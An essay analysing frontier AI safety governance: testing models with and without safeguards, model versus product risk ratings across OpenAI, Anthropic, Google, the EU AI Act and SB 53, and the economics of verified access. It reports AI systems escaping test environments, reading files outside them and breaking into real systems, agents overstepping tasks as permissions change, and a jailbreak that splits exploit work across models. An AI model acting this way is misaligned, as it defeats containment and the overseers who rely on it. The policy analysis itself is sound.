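The argument for testing without safeguards is that safeguards can fail. A thief might steal the weights, an attacker might find a jailbreak, or a developer might approve the wrong customer. In Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts with safeguards off. Anthropic didn't publish a score for Fable 5.1, because Fable's filters send such tasks to Opus 4.8. Testing only Fable would therefore have revealed almost nothing about what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak.

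The same applies in biology. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It would have been hard to reach that judgment by testing a product that refused most biology questions.

An unfiltered test sets an upper limit on the danger only if the testers get the model to perform at its best. In ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working exploit, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 out of 16 steps in a single attempt. When the test software told it to keep trying after it stopped early, the average rose to 12.6. A patient criminal with better tools might get further than either result.

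Running a model without its usual safeguards can also be dangerous. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tested its production safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the agents were working without them. A developer's test environment therefore needs strong containment, even though no customer can use it.

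The argument for testing the finished product is that most people can't reach the unfiltered model. OpenAI's experts saw GPT-6 Astra discover previously unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that escaped a browser's protections. As eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes, this doesn't mean every Astra user can get such an attack by asking. To estimate the harm from a public release, a developer also has to know how often the filters fail, how much effort it takes to bypass them, and how many people will try.

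Product tests can also miss risks, because attackers can combine products. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 write exploits for known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. It succeeded in four sessions by asking Fable for pieces that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would make Fable's contribution small. Anthropic could test this by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone.

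Developers need to test both the unfiltered model and the version offered through each channel. If the unfiltered model can't do something dangerous, the developer doesn't have to worry much about the filters for that subject. If it can, the developer needs to know how well each channel's safeguards prevent it.

### What a complete report would list

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For a model sold through several channels, each result would need at least the following details:

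- the exact version of the weights, and whether it had refusal training
- the system prompt, tools, time limit and computing effort
- which filters were on, and their date or version number
- what happened after a flag: a refusal, an automatic zero, or an answer from another named model
- the share of tasks and of individual steps that the filters affected
- the channel, account type and retention arrangement that the configuration matches, if any
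- who ran the test, and what access they had

Testing every combination would be impractical. Two versions of the weights, three system prompts, two sets of tools and four filter settings already make 48 combinations. A developer could instead run its main tests on the unfiltered model and on each configuration it sells, then publish a separate score for every channel. When it changes a filter, it could repeat only the affected tests.

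Anthropic's smaller audit of version 5.1 comes close to this for one restricted channel. It tested Mythos with every filter on except the cyber ones, which is roughly what a vetted security team gets, and found it slightly more willing than Fable to help with forbidden hacking. The same audit with only the biology filters lifted would show how the model behaves for an approved life scientist.

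## Is the risk rating given to the model or to the product?

A developer that has tested its model with and without safeguards still has to decide whether to rate the risk of the model or of each product built on it. A model rating describes the most dangerous things the weights can do. If those capabilities cross a threshold, every product that uses the model must have stronger safeguards. A product rating describes the risk of a single product, given its users, tools and setting.

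A model that can help someone grow a dangerous virus has the same model rating in a children's spelling app as in a laboratory assistant that can order DNA, but the two products carry different risks. The laboratory assistant needs strict control over who uses it and what it orders. In the spelling app, the main danger may be a bad reply to a child in distress, which biology thresholds don't cover.

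### How three developers word their policies

Most developers' safety policies start from the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them include capability thresholds. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, matched levels of ability to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, which researches AI governance.

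The three largest American developers now also take some account of the product in their policies. The table compares the wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026).

| Developer | What can cross a threshold | How the setting matters | Allowance for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
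| OpenAI | A "covered system", usually a model but sometimes an agent | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" can require a new assessment | "Trust-based Access" can count as a safeguard |
| Anthropic | "AI systems" that meet a "capability or usage threshold" | One threshold covers systems that are "highly relied on" | "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" |
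| Google | "frontier AI models or systems", judged "absent mitigation measures" | "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" | Can skip the capability assessment for some releases to "trusted testers" |

OpenAI gives its risk rating mostly to the model and decides separately whether to allow each deployment. A Capabilities Report covers what the model could help a skilled attacker do, based on a version that hardly ever refuses. A Safeguards Report covers a particular deployment and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release.

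OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, came closer to a product rating, because the company scored each model again after adding safeguards and used the second score to decide whether to release it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI called rerunning capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach", and it now assesses each safeguard separately. This is an improvement, because capability tests of a protected model, like Anthropic's hacking tests of Fable 5 with its filters on, don't show how well the safeguards resist attack.

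Under trust-based access, OpenAI can argue that the people admitted won't use the model to cause severe harm. Its evidence might include identity checks, a gradual expansion to more users, and measures that stop banned users from opening new accounts. A model with a high risk rating could then have loose filters in one channel without violating the framework.

Anthropic's biology thresholds depend only on a model's abilities, but its threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends partly on how the model is used. A model meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The same model in a chat app without such access might not meet it. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later perhaps in government.

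Anthropic planned for separate channels long before it had Fable and Mythos. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to fit safeguards to "the deployment context and group of expected users", with vetting to compensate for looser filters. However, the duty that follows from a rating has since weakened. In February 2026 the company separated the safeguards it plans to adopt by itself from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

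Google can release a model to trusted testers without first measuring its dangerous abilities, but it must first judge that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached the threshold. This is a reasonable way to handle a trial, provided the group of testers stays small.

The companies must also decide when a changed model needs a new rating. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It reassesses a version that has gained enough ability to undermine Google's earlier assessment. A fine-tuned version can therefore share a rating with the original model even though its weights differ. OpenAI normally requires no extra safeguards for a fine-tuned version of a model it has rated below High, unless it has reason to expect a large gain in ability.

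### OpenAI's ratings, from ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company requires safeguards before releasing a model with either rating, and also during development if the model is Critical.

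OpenAI first gave its High rating to a product. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and work with a user's connected accounts, and treated it as High for biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The agent's tools were a good reason for caution, since OpenAI had said in its framework that its biology tests cover practical steps, such as ordering materials online, as well as the quality of a model's advice.

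In August 2025 OpenAI gave the same rating to a general model, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which people could use without the agent's tools. GPT-6 Astra, another general model, also has it. This suggests that the agent's tools brought the rating forward by a few weeks, and that the model's own abilities would soon have required it.

OpenAI's cyber ratings have applied to models from the start. The company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and OpenAI confirmed that rating on 1 September.

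Even this model rating assumes some kind of product. One way to reach Critical is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The exploit results OpenAI published for Astra reflected the access that Daybreak Blue would give approved defenders, not the default settings. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In that test, Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

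The model rating was most useful before there was a product to rate. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. A rating of the finished app would have come too late for these measures.

OpenAI's framework also requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never fully halted work on Astra, because it announced the Critical rating in the same post as its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. It had at least acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical three weeks earlier, which matters more than the date of the rating. But a company that sets both the rating and the standard for safeguards can choose when to announce them. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models have begun to reach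 the top thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Astra also makes it harder to separate the model from the product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk, and that it trained the model to allow this. The same weights can therefore produce different trained refusals for different accounts.

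### A product that inherits a rating

OpenAI combined the two kinds of rating when it launched dots on 29 September. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and can work for a user for long periods. OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings of High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It then wrote a separate Safeguards Report for dots and published a summary.

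OpenAI's tests showed that Astra's cyber filters worked about as well in dots as in Codex. In both, they blocked 92% of attempts at exploit development and red-teaming. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex.

Other tests covered the risks of running for a long time. In one, a dot worked through a series of related tasks in which its permissions often changed without anyone telling it. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs because the dot had moderately overstepped its task, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, the figure rose to 19.7%. No run led to a severe breach.

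A biology or cyber rating can't measure this problem, because the problem depends on how long the agent works and how much it carries over. It would rarely show up in an ordinary chat session. Still, because the ratings were inherited, OpenAI didn't have to establish again that Astra can write exploits, and could test what was new about dots.

### One finding about Mythos, several products

Anthropic's September finding about known biological weapons led to filters for the public and exemptions for vetted scientists. Both are among the safeguards planned in the company's policy for models at that threshold.

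According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic has also moved Claude Security to Mythos 5.2, so the same weights support a third product besides Fable and Mythos.

If Anthropic had rated only the products, Fable might have received a low biology rating because its filters block most professional work. The company could then have used that rating to justify relaxing the filters that produced it. Rating the unfiltered model avoids this circularity because the result doesn't depend on the filters.

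Hacking was a main reason for restricting Mythos, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy deals specifically with it. OpenAI and Google both have cyber thresholds. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's restrictions on Astra with a published definition of Critical, but Anthropic's scaling policy has no similar definition for Mythos. Anthropic could fix this by adding a cyber threshold and stating which safeguards it requires in each channel.

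### Separate rules for models and products in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and products. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the supplier's further duties include testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

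The Act's "high-risk" category, by contrast, depends largely on what a system is for, such as hiring, exam grading or credit scoring. If a firm builds a tool on Claude to rank job applicants, it generally takes on the duties for a high-risk system, such as managing risk and providing for human oversight, while Anthropic keeps its duties for the model. A recipe app on the same model would not be high-risk. A company that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can also take on the high-risk duties, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

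Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor test of danger because someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

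The Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, makes the product part of the model's risk assessment. Signatories have to consider the model's tools, its release strategy, the level of human oversight and the number of users. The code also lists access for vetted users as a possible safeguard. A developer that signs can therefore still offer looser limits in one channel if it can justify the remaining risk.

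### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to models. It covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report stating its intended uses and any general restrictions. Offering an unchanged model through a new channel doesn't obviously require a new report. California regulates some products separately, such as companion chatbots under SB 243.

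SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the new American and European rules. It uses the legal limits on computing power, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't. Anthropic also deals with SB 53's definitions outside its scaling policy. A model can therefore fall under the law without reaching any of its developer's own thresholds.

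SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Most other products built on a model fall under at least one of these laws, but a military edition may fall under neither in its main use, so the contract with the agency matters more.

### Ratings by outsiders

Common Sense Media rates products for a particular audience, so its "High Risk" rating for under-18s means something quite different from OpenAI's "High" for biology. A parent who confused the two might mistake a chatbot's knowledge of biology for the main danger to a teenager.

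Product ratings can find faults that a model test would miss. In Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT, for example, one alert to a parent arrived three days late. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including self-harm and eating disorders, but better replies from the model don't fix a late alert.

An outside rating of a consumer app provides little evidence about catastrophic misuse, because a child-safety tester has no reason to ask for help with a pathogen. The rating can also go out of date as soon as the developer changes the app.

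### What each rating misses

A model can be below every threshold and still be dangerous in some uses. A hospital might use a model with limited capabilities to decide which patients a doctor sees first. If it consistently underestimates the urgency of one kind of heart attack, patients could die, even though the model can't write an exploit or design a virus. The EU's rules for high-risk systems can cover a case like this, but the three companies' thresholds largely don't.

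Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings fills only part of this gap, because it concerns sabotage by the AI system itself. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company worried that officials might use an obedient model for mass surveillance. That danger depends on the customer's powers and access to data. A more capable model could make it worse, but a test of the weights can't measure it.

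A product rating has the opposite weakness, because it can make a dangerous model look safe as long as its safeguards hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would contribute to 10 serious attacks a year without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent 99% of them, leaving 0.1 a year. If the safeguards fail completely for one month, the expected number for that year rises to about 0.9, roughly nine times as many. A rating of the protected product alone would not show how much the risk depends on the safeguards.

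Product ratings can also miss connections between products. Separate ratings for Fable and Mythos would not have shown that a jailbreak of one could lead to the closure of both. A developer also could not rate every product in detail, because thousands of operators build on its API and many change their tools and instructions without telling the developer.

The model rating should therefore determine whether a developer needs stronger safeguards, and an assessment of each channel should determine which safeguards are enough. If a channel's filters are looser, the developer should state in the assessment what replaces them and give evidence that the replacement works. OpenAI's treatment of dots comes closest to this. The developer should repeat the assessment when it adds a tool, admits a new group of users or weakens a filter, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

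## When tailoring beats one rule for everyone

Once a developer knows how dangerous an ability is, it has to decide who may use it. Verifying users costs money, keeps out some legitimate users and still lets in some people who will misuse the ability, so it isn't always better than applying one rule to everyone.

### Three policies compared

Suppose a model is good at one dual-use task, such as writing exploits. B legitimate users would each gain b from this ability, and M misusers would each cause harm h. Verification costs k and admits a share t of the legitimate users and a share f of the misusers. The table uses invented numbers, with 10,000 legitimate users who would each gain 1 and 20 misusers who would each cause harm of 1,000. Verification costs 500 and admits 60% of the legitimate users and 5% of the misusers.

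| Policy | Net benefit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all | Bb − Mh | 10,000 − 20,000 = −10,000 |
| Closed to all | 0 | 0 |
| Open to the verified | tBb − fMh − k | 6,000 − 1,000 − 500 = 4,500 |

If the check admits 30% of misusers, the harm rises to 6,000 and the result falls to −500, so the developer would do better to close the ability to everyone. Verification breaks even at f = 0.275, so in this example the check must stop more than 72.5% of misusers to be better than no access.

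The check also has to tell the two groups apart. If it admits both at the same rate (t = f), the result is t(Bb − Mh) − k, which is always worse than the better of the other two policies. A filter that uses only the text of a request has this problem with dual-use requests, so Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes answering them only for verified users.

The share f and the harm h are easy to misjudge. f has to include misusers who fool the check, steal a verified account or move over from another channel. h should include only harm that misusers couldn't do with other tools, and it shrinks as rival models improve. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months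 earlier. If that gap holds, a restriction that makes sense at launch may be too strict within a year.

Developers can also combine policies by giving everyone else a filtered version, as Anthropic does with Fable. Suppose the 4,000 legitimate users who fail verification get half the benefit from the filtered version, and 2% of the 19 rejected misusers get past its filters. The filtered version then adds 2,000 in benefit and about 380 in harm. This raises the total from 4,500 to about 6,100, though false positives reduce the gain.

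### When the harm is very large or uncertain

The best policy depends on h. The next table adds a narrower form of verification, which costs 200 and admits only 10% of legitimate users and 0.2% of misusers. The other numbers stay the same.

| Harm per misuser | Open to all | Wide verification | Narrow verification | Closed to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 5,400 | 796 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10,000 | 4,500 | 760 | 0 |
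| 10,000 | −190,000 | −4,500 | 400 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −1,990,000 | −94,500 | −3,200 | 0 |

Opening the ability to everyone is best when h is below about 240. Wide verification is best from about 240 to about 4,900, and narrow verification is best from about 4,900 to 20,000. Above 20,000, closing the ability to everyone is best.

If each misuser could cause harm of 1,000,000, wide verification would be worth having only if f, the share of misusers it admitted, were below about one in 3,600. Checks of documents and employers are unlikely to be that reliable, and proving that they were would be very hard. If an auditor sent 100 impostors and the developer rejected them all, the auditor could be about 95% confident that f was below 3%. To show with the same confidence that f was low enough for the catastrophic case, the auditor would have to send about 11,000 impostors, and the developer would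 have to reject them all. This supports the developers' practice of banning the worst acts for everyone, including approved users.

A developer rarely knows h in advance. Suppose h has a 99% chance of being 100 and a 1% chance of being 100,000, for an average of 1,099. A developer that planned only for the likely case would open the ability to everyone. That would be the right choice 99% of the time, but the expected loss would be about 12,000. Wide verification has an expected gain of about 4,400, with a 1% chance of losing 94,500. A cautious developer might prefer narrow verification, which has an expected gain of only about 760 but would lose far less if h is 100,000.

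Uncertainty is also a reason to start with a narrow group, because a developer can admit more people after a few months without incident but can't undo an attack.

### Structured access and help for defenders

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the general case for controlling how people use a model rather than publishing it. Under structured access, people can use a model but don't get the information needed to copy or modify it. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a website or an API, was an early example. The developer can set different rules for different types of user, watch for violations, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

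Shevlane thinks publishing part of a model is a poor compromise because users get either too little to run it or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't run the chatbot unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them full use of it.

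Companies that make DNA to order already vet their customers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points to US guidance that these companies should confirm that customers are legitimate scientists and compare orders with known pathogens. The paper suggests similar vetting for dual-use AI, after the developer has studied the threats and weighed drawbacks against benefits to decide which uses merit access.

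*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) goes further and argues that developers should actively give cyber defenders an advantage. It criticises developers for looking mainly at how people could misuse an ability and not at whether important defenders could safely adopt it. In the formula, that means counting Mh and neglecting Bb. The proposal, called differential access, has three levels:

- **Promote access** for lower-risk abilities, through open release, early access or financial help.
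- **Manage access** for medium-risk abilities, with identity checks and priority for certain defenders.
- **Deny by default** for the most dangerous abilities, with exceptions for a few defenders.

Even the strictest level admits some users, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open one that is nearly as good, and defenders with nothing comparable would fall behind. Blocking an ability for everyone can therefore be worse than the zero assigned to it in the formula. If blocking it left defenders worse off by 2,000, verification would be the better choice as long as f stayed below 0.375, so even the check that admitted 30% of misusers would be worth having.

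Differential access also means choosing defenders by how securely they can use the ability and how much others depend on them. A company that fixes a browser protects everyone who uses it, so a group that makes up 10% of legitimate users could provide far more than 10% of the benefit. That would make the narrow policy look much better than in the table. Under another scheme in *Asymmetry by Design*, almost nobody could use the most capable system, but its owner would run simulated attacks for other organisations.

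### How wide the circle should be

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues for broad access to AI for cybersecurity, saying it doesn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants clear criteria, identity checks and increasing automation, so that small organisations can qualify as well as large ones. But in April it limited its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that these users might not get zero data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user.

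Anthropic began with a narrower group, the Glasswing members, which it had largely chosen itself. The two approaches correspond roughly to wide and narrow verification in the table, so the better choice depends on how much harm someone could do by misusing the model. The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. Wide access seems right for abilities that other available models nearly match, and narrow access for abilities that only one or two models have.

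Published criteria let a rejected applicant see what is missing and try again, an advantage the formula doesn't include. An impostor can also use them to learn what to fake, but this matters less when the evidence is hard to fake.

### Objections to private gatekeepers

A company that decides who gets access has its own interests. Suppose the developer in the first example earns a fifth of the benefit to users as revenue and bears 1% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Opening access to everyone would earn it 1,800, while requiring verification would earn it 690, so it would prefer the policy that leaves society 10,000 worse off.

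Making the developer pay for more of the harm would help. In the example, the developer would prefer verification once it paid for about 7% of the harm. Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and both say liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

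Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers. He answered that governments can set the rules that developers apply, much as the law sets a drinking age and shops enforce it. He also doubted that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them on people. Similarly, an employee can't use an AI surveillance system on the boss. This is a good argument against assuming that open access is fair, but it doesn't show that a company's choices are fair.

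*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators rather than developers run the tiers, with separate levels for learning, exploration and frontier work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports giving the government power to block releases. Lifland sees many serious problems with this but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. The June export order shows how badly a hurried official decision can turn out. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process. If that process covered access to individual tiers, it would also protect rejected applicants.

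The formula adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. Outside researchers couldn't use Mythos Preview, and Chinese firms couldn't use any of the leading US models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. Academic access is uneven too, since some of the ten programmes examined in *After the Award* (2026) are run by a single university or for a single US state. Unequal access can also raise the total harm, because attackers may turn to organisations that lack the best defences. This strengthens the case for letting approved firms serve clients who can't qualify for access themselves.

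Verification also reduces privacy, since users may have to hand over identity documents and let the developer log their work. If each of the 6,000 admitted users valued that loss at 0.1, the total of 600 would exceed the 500 it costs to run the check. At 0.75 each, the loss would cancel the whole gain. People who refuse to apply for this reason lower t, and society would want to admit some of them, such as a security adviser to dissidents who doesn't want to appear in a foreign company's records.

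The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the checks work. In the example, verification is the best policy if f is 5% but worse than closing if f is 30%. The developers' programme pages don't give this figure. Anthropic now has outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, with access to its models much like an employee's, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. They could run the impostor test and publish the result. Testing with 100 impostors would be enough to distinguish a check that lets 5% through from one that lets 30% through.

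### When one rule for everyone is better

Checking users does little good when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. An AI agent that ignores its instructions may do so whether its user is a careful hospital or a thief. Suppose each legitimate user gains 1 unit of benefit, but the model accidentally causes 1.2 units of harm per user. Serving 6,000 verified users would then produce a net loss of 1,200 units, even if the check cost nothing and stopped every misuser. Selecting users helps only if those chosen can contain the model better, for example by running it on an isolated network.

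Johnson reports that this danger became real over the summer, when models from several companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases broke into real systems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources describe debates at the two companies over unreleased models that have proved hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees doubt that the companies can release these models safely. Some people favour keeping the most advanced models inside the companies, while others would stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and disagree about whether the problem can be fixed, but checking passports clearly wouldn't fix it.

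Closing a model to all customers doesn't eliminate the risk either, because the developer's own staff still use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The risk from a model closed to all customers is therefore zero only if the developer also keeps its own use safe. The developer may need to strictly limit internal use or not train the model at all.

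Stolen weights are another case for one rule. A thief can run the model without accounts, filters or logs, so the terms of each channel no longer matter. Suppose a theft has a 1% chance of happening and would cause harm of 1,000,000. The expected loss of 10,000 applies to all three policies, including closing access to everyone, because the weights exist in each case. The ranking stays the same, but the result for verification falls from 4,500 to −5,500. The developer would have done better to secure its servers first or not to train the model. Extra channels can make theft more likely if they require copies of the weights in more places, such as other companies' clouds or government networks.

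### Anthropic's pause on general release

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower growth in AI abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed full internal use of one model and the training of another.

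The pause on general release fits the calculation. A more capable model raises h, so its filters have to let fewer misusers through. If h rose from 1,000 to 5,000, filters that failed against 2% of misusers would have to fail against only 0.4% to keep the expected harm the same. Until they did, the developer would have good reason to withhold the model from the public, even if the filters were adequate for its current models.

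Weak classifiers are a much poorer reason to make vetted security teams wait than the public, because Anthropic already lifts some of those classifiers for the teams. A pause on "general" release still lets Anthropic give approved users a new model first, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. If it does so again, the pause will be tailored by channel. If vetted users wait as long as the public, either Anthropic has other concerns about the new models or its rule is stricter than the stated reason requires.

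In June, Anthropic accepted a wide safety margin in place of a precise biology classifier for Fable 5. It apparently doesn't think a wide margin is enough for its next models, perhaps because a successful jailbreak would do more damage, or because a wider margin would make the product much less useful.

The delay in internal use is closer to uniform gating. Anthropic knows its own employees far better than it knows any customer, but it still limited their use of a model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Those steps make most sense as protection against what the model itself might do, so more thorough vetting of staff wouldn't have replaced them.

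Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Of the three delays, only this one also protects the new model from theft, because its weights don't exist yet. Lifland estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down, but it has little bearing on the pause on general release, which is meant to keep people from misusing models that already exist.

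Critics of the essay want much more than it proposes. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary pauses.

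For now Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause, and every week of delay costs it revenue. Amodei has proposed that the government be able to block both releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Even without a new law, Anthropic could publish the maximum failure rate it will accept from the classifiers before resuming general release, and let the evaluators inside the company confirm that the classifiers meet it.
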